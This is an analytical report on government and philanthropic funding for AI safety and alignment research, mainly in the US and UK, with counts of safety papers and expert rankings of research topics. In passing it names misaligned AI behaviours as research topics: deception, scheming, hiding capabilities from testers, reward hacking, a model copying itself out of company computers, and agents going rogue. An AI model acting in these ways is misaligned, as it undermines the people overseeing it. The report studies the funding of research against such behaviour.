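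The American government also funds AI safety outside CAISI's budget. NSF's dedicated call for safe learning systems paid for eleven projects, and the Air Force supports Sharon Li's work on human-aligned learning. Congress also set aside $30 million in 2026 for the pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives academics access to computing power and data. They will use it both for alignment research and to make models more powerful.

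### The bills to expand CAISI

Members of Congress from both parties want to give CAISI more money, but they have not agreed how much. On 25 June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would write the centre into law. The bill would authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032, twice the current level. Authorisation only permits the spending, so Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year.

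Obernolte called his own bill's figure "insufficient". He proposed an amendment for $100 million a year, then withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know how much the centre needed. The committee's Republican chairman, Brian Babin, said he too supported a higher figure but did not want to endanger the bill. FedScoop reports that the senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, would have backed the amendment.

So the obstacle in June was the committee's lack of a cost estimate for the work, rather than open opposition to spending more. That is awkward for supporters of targeted funding, who should be able to say what the extra $80 million a year would buy.

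Hiring may constrain the centre as much as its budget does. Kratsios told the committee that people with the skills to test advanced models can easily earn more in the private sector. The bill would also cap the number of "critical technical experts" CAISI could hire. Obernolte offered an amendment to remove the cap, then withdrew that one as well. With the cap in place, a large budget increase might go mainly to contractors and computing power. It could also go to outside researchers if Congress wanted CAISI to make grants.

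A bipartisan group of four senators introduced a bill in February 2026 that would likewise put CAISI into law. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center* describes the bill's other provisions, which include prize competitions, testing tools for cybersecurity, and safeguards against AI-enabled chemical and biological threats. These again mostly concern misuse and adoption. Little in either bill is certain to fund research on how models acquire the wrong goals.

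The general science budget is less secure than CAISI's small one. For fiscal 2027 the president proposed cutting NSF by nearly 55%. The House bill would give NSF $7.0 billion, about 20% below the current level, according to COSSA's *FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of its bill, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $8.8 billion for NSF, slightly more than in 2026, and $1.1 billion for NIST. The summary does not mention CAISI.

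The House and Senate figures for NSF differ by $1.8 billion, which is 180 times CAISI's annual budget. Nobody has a reliable figure for the share of NSF's money that alignment researchers win in open competition. If it is even 1%, a cut on the House's scale, spread evenly, would cost them about $17.5 million a year, while the Obernolte bill would add only $10 million a year to CAISI's current funding. Anyone who lobbies for a reserved programme and ignores the general budget could therefore see alignment research lose more money than it gains.

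The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that voters cared a good deal about AI, but that the shape of any legislation remains unclear. Bills not enacted before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

### Britain

The British government gives its AI safety body, AISI, a much larger share of its AI money. In the June 2025 Spending Review, AISI received £240 million, or 12%, of the £2 billion for the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. Highways Magazine, a trade publication, reports that the £2 billion covers 2026-27 to 2029-30. If AISI's allocation covers the same four years, it averages £60 million a year.

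The rest of the plan's money goes mostly to computing power and industry. The plan includes a twentyfold expansion of the AI Research Resource, the British counterpart of the American scheme for academics. In the review, the government also promised up to £750 million for a supercomputer at Edinburgh University, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The machine could cost three times as much as AISI. Universities across the country will be able to use it, and an alignment researcher with a good experiment might benefit more from it than from a small grant.

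The newest figures come from HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published on 24 October, four days before the Budget. The chancellor, John Healey, announced an additional £120 million for AISI to test AI systems, do research and develop technical standards. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) added up the separate items and reached £621 million, a total the government did not give.

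Two-thirds of that sum, £415 million, is for security:

- £165 million for defences against biological threats, including a new AI Biosecurity Lab
- £120 million for AISI
- £70 million for a centre that will use AI to find weaknesses in computer systems
- £60 million for a National Cyber Shield, which will use AI agents to defend against cyberattacks.

The other £206 million supports British AI companies, public procurement, local partnerships, chip design, research on the economics of AI, and a prize for useful applications.

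The emphasis on cyberattacks reflects the news. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that governments and companies shut down websites on 22 October after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. It also mentions the security incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models during testing. Better cyber defences help whether an attacker or a model itself causes the trouble, but they do not make a model less likely to cause it. Britain would need most of the £295 million for biological and cyber defences even if every AI model did exactly what its users wanted.

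One item in the Budget falls between defence and alignment. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) lists £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents in which AI agents go rogue. The unit will deal with the consequences of failed alignment, and its investigations could give researchers valuable evidence, but its job is to respond to incidents, which few people would call alignment research.

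The Treasury's announcement gives no period for AISI's additional £120 million. By contrast, the £23 million for the AI Economics Institute covers three years, and research on AI and jobs gets £10 million a year. If AISI spends the extra money evenly over three years, its annual budget will rise from about £60 million to about £100 million. If it spends it all in one year, its budget will triple to about £180 million that year and then fall back.

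### One ratio, many denominators

AISI's £120 million is 19% of the £621 million in the October package. This share changes a lot with the choice of total, so it is only a rough measure of how much weight the government gives to AI safety.

techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026), by the trade association for British technology companies, counts more than £700 million. Its list has two sums that EconoTimes' does not: a £60 million AI Pathfinder Fund for work across government, and another £20 million for research and procurement. On that count AISI's share is 17%. EconoTimes published its total before the Budget and techUK published its own afterwards, so neither made a mistake.

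OpenAI and Anthropic will also give the new biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in model credits, access and technical help. The £621 million excludes this contribution because it is in kind and the companies set the prices of their own credits. Including it would lower AISI's share to 15%. A headline figure of "£800 million for AI" in a press release could still include it.

The October package is the latest addition to a larger budget. The next table includes AISI's earlier £240 million in the numerator wherever the denominator also includes earlier spending.

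| AISI money | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|
| £120m, October 2026 | £415m for the package's four security items | 29% |
| £120m, October 2026 | £621m, all the items that EconoTimes lists | 19% |
| £120m, October 2026 | About £700m, techUK's count after the Budget | 17% |
| £240m, Spending Review 2025 | £2bn for the AI Opportunities Action Plan | 12% |
| £360m, both allocations | £2.62bn, the plan and the October items together | 14% |
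| £360m, both allocations | £4.22bn, adding UKRI's £1.6bn for AI | 9% |

The last row adds the main public funder of British research, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI). The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science* (2026) gives UKRI's spending aimed directly at AI as £1.6 billion over four years. This includes work UKRI does for the department, which may already be in the £2 billion plan. If the whole £1.6 billion is already in the plan, the share goes back up to 14%. If none of it is, 9% is still too high, because the table leaves out the "significant additional" AI money in UKRI's general budget.

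Repeated announcements make the larger totals even less certain. In March 2026, HM Treasury's *UK will win AI race as Chancellor sets out economic ‘big choices’* (2026) presented £2.5 billion for AI and quantum computing together, including £500 million for promising British AI companies. The Spending Review had already promised up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit with much the same purpose, so the two sums could well be the same money. Adding the March figure to the table would risk double counting, and would also bring quantum computing into a comparison with AI safety funding.

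12% to 14% is probably the most defensible range for judging whether safety gets enough attention within AI policy, because it covers the main multi-year plan and avoids the more obvious double counting. The 19% figure covers a single announcement made during an AI security scare.

The numerator is even harder to settle. Counting the whole £415 million as "AI safety" brings the share of the October package to 67%. A minister could reasonably defend that figure, since broad definitions of safety include protection against misuse. An estimate for alignment alone would have to start from AISI's £120 million and subtract spending on testing, standards and research on other risks, but AISI does not publish the split. Alignment's share of the package would be 5% if it received a quarter of AISI's money, and 2% if it received a tenth.

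Outsiders have no good way to work out how much of AISI's £240 million goes to alignment research. The Alignment Project's £27 million equals about 11% of that budget, but part of the £27 million comes from companies, charities and other governments. The project's total also excludes the salaries of AISI's own alignment researchers. A test that AISI develops to check a new model's behaviour may also become a research tool for people who study alignment, and any division of its cost between the two uses would be arbitrary.

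The October package could also pay for safety work outside AISI. The Treasury wants its extra money for research and development procurement to support "AI security, assurance and safe adoption" as well as health and care. Assurance means checking that a system works as its supplier claims. A company could use such a contract to build a tool for detecting deceptive models, but it could equally use it to test hospital software. techUK notes that the government's plan for independent AI assurance has no dedicated funding line.

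Even an exact figure for alignment's share of AI funding would not show that the share was too low, because supercomputers cost hundreds of millions of pounds while a theoretical research group needs little more than salaries. A government could reasonably spend 2% of its AI money on alignment if the good researchers had all the support they could use, and one that spent 20% could still neglect the most promising work.

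### Canada, India, the European Union and China

Other governments give safety a smaller place in their AI plans than Britain does, judging by the few that publish a separate figure.

Canada announced C$2.4 billion for AI in its April 2024 federal budget. It assigned C$2 billion to computing power and C$50 million, about 2% of the total, to a Canadian AI Safety Institute. As in Britain, the institute's purpose is wider than alignment.

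India's cabinet approved ₹10,372 crore (about $1.25 billion) for the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024, to be spent over five years. The mission's Safe and Trusted AI strand received ₹20.46 crore, or 0.2% of the total, while computing capacity received 44%. The safety strand funds work on subjects such as bias, privacy and algorithm auditing, so alignment in the strict sense probably gets very little of the money.

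The gap between 0.2% in India and 12% in Britain may reflect more than how much each government cares about safety. India was building computing capacity it lacked, which raised its total AI spending and so lowered safety's share. Its AI plan also paid for safety as one of several research subjects, whereas Britain created an institute with a large technical staff. Both governments could also be funding relevant work at universities under other headings.

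The European Commission says it invests about €1 billion a year in AI through its research and digital programmes. This figure does not separate safety from other AI spending. In February 2025 the Commission also announced InvestAI, a plan to mobilise €200 billion. Private investors had promised three-quarters of that, so the total is not comparable with the €1 billion of public spending.

China does not publish a total for public AI spending. Ministries, provinces, cities and state-backed investment funds all contribute, and the investment funds may expect to get their money back. With no total for AI and no separate figure for safety, any estimate of the ratio between them would be guesswork.

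### Private money

Companies spend far more. Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on computing and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, or about $61 million a day. At that rate, it would spend the equivalent of CAISI's annual budget in four hours and the equivalent of AISI's two allocations, which total £360 million, in about eight days. The AISI comparison uses the exchange rate implied by EconoTimes' report that £600 million is worth roughly $800 million.

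Most of that money does not pay for safety research. By Gan's figures, up to about $240 million in the quarter does, and that amount is a fairer comparison with AISI's budget. Before the October increase, AISI had about $80 million for a whole year, and this covered much more than research.

Governments therefore cannot match the companies' research budgets, even with a large increase in public funding. But AISI can test several companies' models before release and report its findings to ministers, which a developer has no reason to do for its rivals.

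Philanthropic funding is closer in size to government programmes. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic funder known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy, granted $160 million to the non-profit Resolution. That is almost exactly equal to the £120 million that Britain added to AISI's budget three months later. It is also sixteen times CAISI's annual budget, and more than the $120 million that the House bill would authorise for CAISI over six years.

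A large private grant leaves the recipient dependent on one donor's judgement, and a donor can change its priorities faster than Congress can. So although such a grant could be taken as evidence that public money would only crowd out private giving, a government that wanted the research to continue whatever any one donor decided would have a reason to contribute. It would have to show that its own support was more stable, which is hard to argue given the recent history of American science budgets.

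### Secrecy, time and money that never arrives

Some public spending on AI safety is secret. Intelligence agencies and defence ministries need to know whether their systems will behave as intended, and they have good reason not to publish the results. Including their research could raise the safety total, but including classified spending on AI weapons and surveillance could raise the AI total by much more. Outsiders know neither number, so they cannot tell whether safety's share of AI spending is higher or lower than it looks. Classified alignment research is of limited use to the wider field because other researchers cannot build on it.

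Comparisons between countries often go wrong because the figures cover different periods. AISI's £240 million (about $320 million) covers four years, while CAISI's $10 million covers one, so AISI's annual funding is about eight times CAISI's. Comparing the totals directly would give a ratio of 32. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put AISI's funding in July 2026 at almost six times CAISI's, and its staff at more than three times. The October increase would raise the ratio from eight to about thirteen if AISI spread it over three years, or to 24 for one year if AISI spent it all in that year.

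In all these versions, the UK spends several times as much on its institute as the US does, despite having a much smaller economy. The versions differ too much to support an argument about the right size for CAISI. Obernolte's $100 million a year would have given CAISI a larger budget than AISI had at the time, but a smaller one than AISI's new budget on the three-year assumption.

Governments also fail to spend money they have announced. In July, members of the House science committee asked Kratsios about nearly $1 billion in NSF grants that had been held up, and about "very large discrepancies" between planned and actual spending in 2026. He said he was unaware of the details. The president had wanted to cut NSF's budget by 57%, but Congress cut it by only about 4%. Laboratories don't receive appropriated money, however, until the agency awards it. The same is true of money for targeted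 programmes, and fewer people will notice when a small new programme's grants are late.

A budget also cannot show whether anyone uses the results. Transformer reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of AI models. The centre continued its testing and research, but people outside government got less for the same $10 million because they could not use the unpublished assessments.

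The most important gap in public budgets is how much safety research general grants fund. Budget documents give totals for agencies and large programmes, not for individual projects such as Li's CAREER award. Suppose that 2% of UKRI's £1.6 billion for AI goes to alignment. That would be £32 million over four years, more than the entire Alignment Project, and it would not appear in any safety total. If the share is 0.1%, general funding contributes only £1.6 million, and the argument for a reserved programme is much stronger. The published budget would be the same in both cases, so someone has to read the grants, or the papers that came out of them, to find out how much goes to alignment.

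## What counts of papers and grants show

Papers are easier to find than the grants behind them, so most estimates of how much safety research is done start from publications. Recent counts show that safety research has grown quickly, and that most of the growth came from outside the organisations and funders dedicated to it. At three leading machine-learning conferences, safety rose from 0.3% of accepted papers in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. But some alignment topics still have very few papers, and a count alone cannot show whether funding would change that.

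### Safety's share of AI papers

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a research group at Georgetown University, produces the widest count. ETO's *Documentation* for its database of scholarly articles describes how staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each one as safety research or not. ETO then trained a classifier to reproduce their judgements and ran it on the rest of the AI literature.

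The latest edition, ETO's *AI safety*, covers English-language articles from 2019 to 2024. It lists 11,829 safety articles with an American author, or 21% of the world total, which implies about 56,000 worldwide. The same calculation with ETO's figures for all AI research gives about 1.85 million articles, so safety makes up roughly 3%. The share is 4.5% in the United States and 1.5% in China, although these figures leave out most research published in Chinese, according to ETO's *Documentation*. Safety research grew faster than AI research as a whole in both countries, by 66% against 35% in the United States and by 365% against 119% in China.

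The previous edition, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, put safety at about 2% of AI research for 2018 to 2023. Some of the apparent rise to 3% may come from changes in the data. The old figures imply about 13,500 American safety articles, more than the new edition finds, even though the new edition replaces 2018 with the much busier 2024. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* mentions improved data on authors' employers, which could explain the lower American count.

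In ETO's test, 27% of the articles the classifier labelled as safety research were about something else, and it missed 20% of the actual safety articles. These errors nearly cancel out in the total, but some of the test articles came from safety-relevant conferences and workshops, so the error rates may differ elsewhere. Two people who independently labelled the same 256 articles agreed on only 75% of them.

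Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, looked only at generative AI, and only at papers from five large companies and six American universities. With the help of a language model, they classed 1,178 of 9,439 papers as safety and reliability research, or 12.5%. The share was about 15% for the companies and 12% for the universities. (These two shares treat the paper's figures for "safety and reliability" and "all generative AI" as separate groups, since only then do they add up to 9,439.)

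The most recent count, *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, covers the 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS from 2019 to 2026, excluding NeurIPS 2026. A language model sorted the papers into four classes based on their titles and abstracts. It put papers on fairness, truthfulness or explaining AI decisions in separate classes from safety. The number of safety papers rose from nine in 2019 to 999 in 2026, with the sharpest jump between 2023 and 2024, when their share rose from 1.5% to 4.2%.

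Delaney and colleagues counted safety papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI by hand. They searched the companies' websites, along with preprints that had safety terms in the title and a first author at one of the three. They found 80 papers but did not count the companies' other papers, so we can't calculate what share of the companies' papers were about safety.

| Count | Literature covered | How a paper counts as safety | Safety's share | Trend |
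|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | English-language AI articles worldwide, 2019–2024 | Classifier trained on staff judgements, broad definition | About 3% | Faster growth than AI as a whole in the US and China |
| Strauss and colleagues | Generative AI papers from five companies and six universities, January 2020 to March 2025 | Language model, covering work before and after a product's release | 12.5% | Companies moving toward alignment and testing |
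| *How much of ML research is about AI safety* | Three machine-learning conferences, 2019–2026 | Language model, excluding fairness, truthfulness and explanation | 4.2% overall | From 0.3% to 8.3% |
| Delaney and colleagues | Safety papers from three companies, January 2022 to July 2024 | Human reading, covering large-scale accidents and misuse | No share (80 papers) | Not measured |

ETO uses a broader definition than the conference count but finds a smaller share, partly because its data stop in 2024 and partly because it counts a wider range of AI research in the total. Its 1.85 million articles include nearly 200,000 that apply AI to medicine, and few of those are likely to study how models acquire goals.

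### How the definition changes the count

The first counts already used "safety" too broadly. For *AI safety* (2020), Juric, Sandic and Brcic searched by keyword for papers published between 1985 and 2019, on topics from explainability to privacy. Common keywords in the results included decision trees, fuzzy systems and genetic algorithms, which have little to do with whether an advanced model pursues its users' aims. Reward hacking, in which a system exploits a flaw in its stated objective, was among the smallest topics.

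ETO's *How we define AI safety* gives a deliberately broad definition that includes robustness, explainability, bias, testing and the training of users. The definition can still miss alignment research, because it tends to leave out papers that mainly reframe a problem or pose questions for later work. Such papers are common in a young field with unsettled questions.

The conference count assigns every safety paper to one of 17 topics, so it can show what happens as the definition narrows.

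| What counts | Papers, 2019–2026 | Share of all accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
| All 17 safety topics | 2,328 | 4.2% |
| The same, without adversarial robustness, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and safeguards | 1,545 | 2.8% |
| Alignment training, scalable oversight, deception, model organisms and agent foundations | 687 | 1.2% |
| Deception, model organisms, agent foundations and control | 75 | 0.1% |

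The third row is closest to alignment in the strict sense. Model organisms are small models that researchers train to misbehave so they can study the fault. Agent foundations is mathematical work on what it means for a system to have goals. Even this row overcounts alignment work, because alignment training includes methods that mainly make chatbots more useful. But the row leaves out interpretability, the largest topic, whose 657 papers would nearly double the total.

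These shares allow a rough guess at how much of Britain's general AI funding might support alignment research. If 1.2% of UKRI's £1.6 billion went to alignment, that would be about £20 million over four years, somewhat less than the Alignment Project's £27 million. If the safety share were as high as in 2026 and the mix of topics stayed the same, the figure would be about £39 million. The guess could easily be several times too high or too low, because many of the papers came from companies or other countries, and a theory paper costs far less than an experiment on a large model.

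### What companies study and what they leave out

Companies concentrate on a few topics. Of the 80 papers that Delaney and colleagues found, 31 were about improving human feedback, 19 about interpretability, 10 about robustness and 9 about safety tests. Only two were about safety by design, the search for new kinds of AI that are easier to prove safe, and one was about model organisms. None were about multi-agent safety, which concerns harm from AI systems interacting with each other, or control, the attempt to keep a model from doing damage even if it has the wrong goals.

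The zero for multi-agent safety exaggerates the gap. Google DeepMind had a team working on game theory and multi-agent systems, and had helped build Melting Pot, a set of tests for cooperation between AI agents. The search missed this work because the first author was based elsewhere or the title lacked the search keywords.

Delaney and colleagues also asked which gaps companies had reason to fill. They expected more company work on control if outsiders showed that it was promising. They were less hopeful about three topics:

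- Model organisms: evidence that models can deceive people might lead to new regulation, or be used against the company in court.
- Multi-agent safety: when several companies' systems cause harm together, it is hard to say which company is to blame.
- Safety by design: any benefits are probably many years away.

A public funder should care more about these incentives than the raw counts, because a grant adds most where companies would otherwise do little. Multi-agent failures also harm third parties. Automated trading programs contributed to the "flash crash" of 2010, when the US stock market briefly lost roughly a trillion dollars, and simple pricing algorithms already appear to have colluded on fuel prices. Collusion between models could also undermine several alignment methods that use one model to check another.

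Judging by conference papers, the gaps have narrowed only a little since 2024. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* found 45 papers on multi-agent safety, nine on control and five on model organisms across all eight years, including papers from universities. Others may already be filling some of the gaps in company research. The British research agency ARIA, for example, has put £59 million into a form of safety by design.

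Governments can have good reasons to fund a topic that companies cover well. Delaney and colleagues note that a company might design safety tests that are easy for its own models to pass, so they see value in government support for testing no matter how much testing companies do.

Strauss and colleagues argue instead that companies already concentrate on alignment and pre-release testing and neglect what happens once people use the products. Only 4% of the company papers and 6% of the university papers dealt with high-stakes matters such as medical and financial uses, misinformation, persuasion or hallucinations. A government that accepted this analysis might reserve money for safety research but spend very little of it on alignment.

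### Who paid for the papers

None of these shares shows how much of the research was paid for by general public funding. The conference count comes closest, because it is based on a full-text search of about 2,300 safety papers for a list of safety organisations and funders. About 600 had a link to one of them. Open Philanthropy appears in the acknowledgements of 120 papers, and the Long-Term Future Fund, the next most often acknowledged philanthropic funder, appears in ten.

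The dedicated organisations' share of safety papers has fallen as the field has grown. They were linked to five of the nine safety papers in 2019, but to only 150 of the 954 that the analysis could retrieve for 2026. The other 800 or so came from people with no visible tie to the safety organisations or their funders. This is the best evidence so far that researchers will work on safety without money reserved for it, but it is incomplete because general NSF grants, company salaries or Chinese state laboratories could have supported those papers. The search also missed an estimated 10% of affiliations.

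Public award data could fill much of this gap. NSF and UKRI publish the title, summary, amount and programme of each grant. Suppose an analyst collects 5,000 AI awards and a classifier flags 200 as possible alignment research. Two readers check all 200, without seeing the programme's name, and confirm 146. They then read a random 400 of the other 4,800 and find two alignment awards, which implies that the classifier missed about 24 overall. Alignment would account for about 170 awards, or 3.4%, and the analyst could add up their value separately for programmes reserved for alignment and for general programmes. The estimate would be rough, since one more find among the 400 would add 12 awards.

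The analyst could also trace safety papers back to the grants that funded them. ETO's *Documentation* for its OpenAlex labels describes safety tags for papers in that open database, and many papers list their grants. This would identify awards that led to safety research even though the award summaries didn't mention it. It would miss projects that produced no papers, so the two methods work best together.

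Neither method would show whether good alignment proposals lose in open competition, because agencies do not normally publish the proposals they reject. An agency could find out from its own files by comparing the scores and success rates of alignment proposals with those of other AI proposals. If alignment proposals did as well as the rest but made up only 1% of the total, the agency would know that too few researchers were applying, and that changing how reviewers score proposals would help little.

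### Why a topic may have few papers

A topic can have few papers because it lacks money, but also because few people know how to work on it, because outsiders cannot get access to the models or data, or because researchers do not find it promising. A low count alone therefore does not show that the topic needs funding.

A general lack of money or people fits the evidence poorly. The number of safety papers at the conferences rose more than a hundredfold in seven years, so machine-learning researchers can evidently move into safety quickly and find some way to pay for it. The move does not obviously hurt their careers either. American safety articles in ETO's latest data average 48 citations, against 34 for all American AI articles in the data. But ETO defines safety so broadly that this comparison is weak evidence about the rarer alignment topics.

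Access to models and data explains more. Delaney and colleagues suggest that interpretability, the largest topic at the conferences, suits universities because it does not need the largest models and leads to publishable papers. Research on how people use chatbots is harder for universities. Strauss and colleagues point out that only the companies have the user logs and incident reports, and a grant cannot buy data that a company refuses to release. They recommend giving outside researchers structured access, and probably legal protection for companies that provide it. But lack of access cannot be why agent foundations has only 27 papers, because much of that work needs no model.

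A lack of interest may explain the small number of papers on agent foundations. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, long a leading supporter of the field, moved away from it after growing pessimistic about getting significant results in time. If the institute is right, 27 papers might be enough. Otherwise, a public funder would still find it hard to persuade a finance ministry to pay for work that the institute had abandoned. The conference count also overstates the shortage, because it leaves out preprints, workshops and blog posts, where much safety research appears.

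Multi-agent safety looks like a better candidate for reserved money. Companies have little reason to study it, and researchers can run many of the experiments on freely available models. Funders could also recruit from a large neighbouring field: ETO counts roughly 23,000 articles between 2019 and 2024 on autonomy, a category that includes multi-agent systems. A small trial call would test whether money is the obstacle. Strong proposals from people who had never worked on safety would give the funder good reason to expand the call, and if few came in, the funder would have spent little to find that out.

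## What experts say should be funded

Researchers who know a neglected topic may have a view on whether more money would produce good work on it, which a count of papers cannot show. Several groups have asked researchers which safety problems matter and where extra funding would help. Most AI researchers want more safety research, but they agree much less on what should come first. Their answers provide little evidence on whether governments should reserve money for safety research.

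### A ranking of research topics

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) provide the most detailed ranking in *Expert Survey*, a study led by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). They divided research on AI reliability and security into 105 topics in 20 categories, and invited 515 researchers to rate them between December 2024 and March 2025. Fifty-three, about one in ten, rated at least one topic. Of the 43 who described their background, roughly half were academics and only one worked mainly for a government.

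Respondents picked the categories closest to their expertise, then rated their agreement with two statements about each topic on a five-point scale. The importance statement was that solving the topic's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. The tractability statement was that an additional targeted investment of about $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to get a "promise" score out of 25, and ranked the 76 topics that had at least three ratings for each statement.

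| Rank | Topic | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting which abilities appear as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| 2 | Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| 3 | Tests for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| 4 | Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
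| 5 | Tests of hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| 6 | Finding abilities that models hide or testers miss | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |
| 22 | Model organisms | 4.07 (14) | 3.86 (14) | 15.70 |
| 32 | Debate | 4.10 (10) | 3.50 (10) | 14.35 |
| 59 | Embedded agency (how an agent reasons about a world that contains it) | 3.55 (11) | 3.09 (11) | 10.96 |
| 76 | The mathematics of how training searches for a good model | 2.00 (3) | 2.33 (3) | 4.67 |

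Respondents preferred practical tests and monitoring to theory. The three lowest-ranked items were all in the theory of deep learning, the study of why neural networks learn as well as they do.

Alignment in the strict sense did only moderately well in the survey. Tests for deception came third and methods for controlling untrusted models came fifteenth, but all five topics under scalable oversight, including debate, ranked between 32nd and 69th. The survey therefore supports public funding for research that detects bad behaviour more strongly than for research on training models to behave well, although its two-year limit also counted against slower work.

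The exact order means little, because so few people rated each topic. At least one person rated the tractability of the top topic without rating its importance. If that person had given it a 2 for importance, it would have dropped from first to joint eighth. The sixth-placed topic has much better support, because 16 people rated it and largely agreed.

O'Brien and colleagues also published a shortlist of 15 topics that were supposed to average at least 4 on both questions. Two of them, unexpected behaviour in groups of AI agents and how language models reason, averaged below 4 on tractability. Applying the stated rule would replace them with the next two qualifying topics, one of which is pluralistic value alignment, or aligning AI when people's values differ.

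The other 29 topics have no rank because too few people rated them. They include every topic in fairness, privacy, ethics and accountability, so the survey is no basis for preferring alignment to research on bias. They also include tests of whether AI can automate AI research, a subject that has since become more pressing. By October 2026, about a quarter of the 103 researchers polled by the publication Cybernews thought that AI could already improve itself, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*.

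### Which topics need public money

A highly ranked topic may not be a good use of public money, because somebody else may already be funding it. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that AI companies, non-profits and government institutes already test models for dangerous capabilities, but think this work is still underfunded. Delaney and colleagues warn that funders who ignore AI companies' plans may duplicate the companies' research, and suggest funding different approaches instead.

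Multi-agent safety meets both conditions better than most topics. Every topic in the survey's multi-agent category ranked in the top 30, and companies have published little on the subject. In IAPS's collection of staff reactions to the US government's AI Action Plan, Joe O'Brien, the survey's lead author, said a planned DARPA programme should take on neglected subjects, such as multi-agent interactions.

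Some topics scored well on importance but poorly on tractability. The largest gap was for controlling access to models, which scored 4.75 for importance and 2.75 for tractability. The gap was also large for securing hardware and software supply chains, preventing theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and stopping a model from copying itself out of a company's computers. Two alignment topics also fit this pattern. One is eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report what it knows even when its training gives it no reason to. The other is iterated distillation and amplification, in which people and AI systems break hard tasks into easier ones and use the results to train a stronger model.

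For these topics, O'Brien and colleagues recommend public programmes that run for two to five years and cost more than $10 million each. They argue that governments can spend more than other funders and wait longer for results. Their concrete proposals are about security, such as protecting supply chains and the computers that run models.

This advice is reasonable, but the survey answers don't fully support it. Respondents doubted that $10 million over two years would achieve much on these topics, but O'Brien and colleagues did not ask them whether $100 million over five years would do better. A topic might score low because it needs expensive equipment, which a larger budget can buy, or because nobody has a good idea of how to proceed, in which case a larger budget could mostly pay for more failed attempts. Securing a data centre probably requires expensive equipment, while researchers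 may well lack a good approach to eliciting latent knowledge.

Spending $10 million on each of the 15 shortlisted topics over two years would cost $75 million a year, seven and a half times CAISI's annual budget. Respondents rated each topic separately, so their ratings do not show whether 15 programmes could all recruit at once. O'Brien and colleagues describe a shortage of researchers with the right skills.

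### The call for one-third of research budgets

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science* in May 2024, Bengio, Hinton and 23 other researchers call on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least one-third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use.

The researchers give several reasons for spending more. They argue that preparing too late would do far more harm than preparing too early. Making models larger will not solve these problems on its own, because some kinds of reliability improve with size while others stay the same or get worse. The researchers also estimate that only 1% to 3% of AI publications concern safety, and infer that more work on these neglected problems may bring progress. They concede that nobody knows whether technical research can solve the problems in time.

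None of these reasons shows why the share should be one-third rather than a tenth or a half. The paper's only explanation for the figure is that it would be "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities". That would be true if a budget were divided equally between safety, capabilities and another area, such as medical applications. If the other two-thirds all went to capabilities, safety would get half as much as capabilities. The fraction is best understood as a judgement that safety should be one of the main purposes of AI research.

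The one-third target also covers much more than alignment, so a government could meet it and still neglect alignment. The paper's list of problems includes bias, tests for dangerous capabilities, and defences against cyberattacks and biological threats. Britain's October 2026 package gives two-thirds of its money to security, and much of that might count towards the target. However, the package isn't a research budget, and little of the money is certain to reach alignment researchers.

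On narrower definitions, the funders with published figures fall well short. Even Britain gives AISI only 12% to 14% of its main AI funding. Gan mentions OpenAI's 2023 pledge to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured to date, over four years, to aligning AI much more capable than people. The pledge is smaller than it seems because it leaves out any computing power OpenAI acquired later. If OpenAI's computing power doubled every year, 20% of its 2023 total would be little more than 1% of its 2027 total.

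It would be risky for a research council to move to one-third at once. A third of UKRI's £1.6 billion for AI would be about £530 million over four years, nearly 20 times the value of the Alignment Project. The number of good proposals might not grow that fast, and a fixed share would tempt applicants to relabel their existing work. But as well as ordinary grants, the researchers suggest prizes and advance market commitments, in which a government promises to buy a product that meets its requirements if somebody develops one.

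### Whether AI researchers want more safety research

The best-known surveys of AI researchers come from AI Impacts, a research organisation. Its 2023 survey received answers from more than 2,700 people who had recently published in leading AI venues. About 70% of them wanted AI safety research to be given more priority, according to DailyAI. TIME's *Katja Grace*, a profile of the group's co-founder, overstates this when it claims that "they all agree on the need to prioritize AI safety research".

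Researchers wanted AI safety to have a higher priority than it had in 2023. Its share of papers at three leading conferences has since risen more than fivefold, so some of those who asked for more may now be satisfied.

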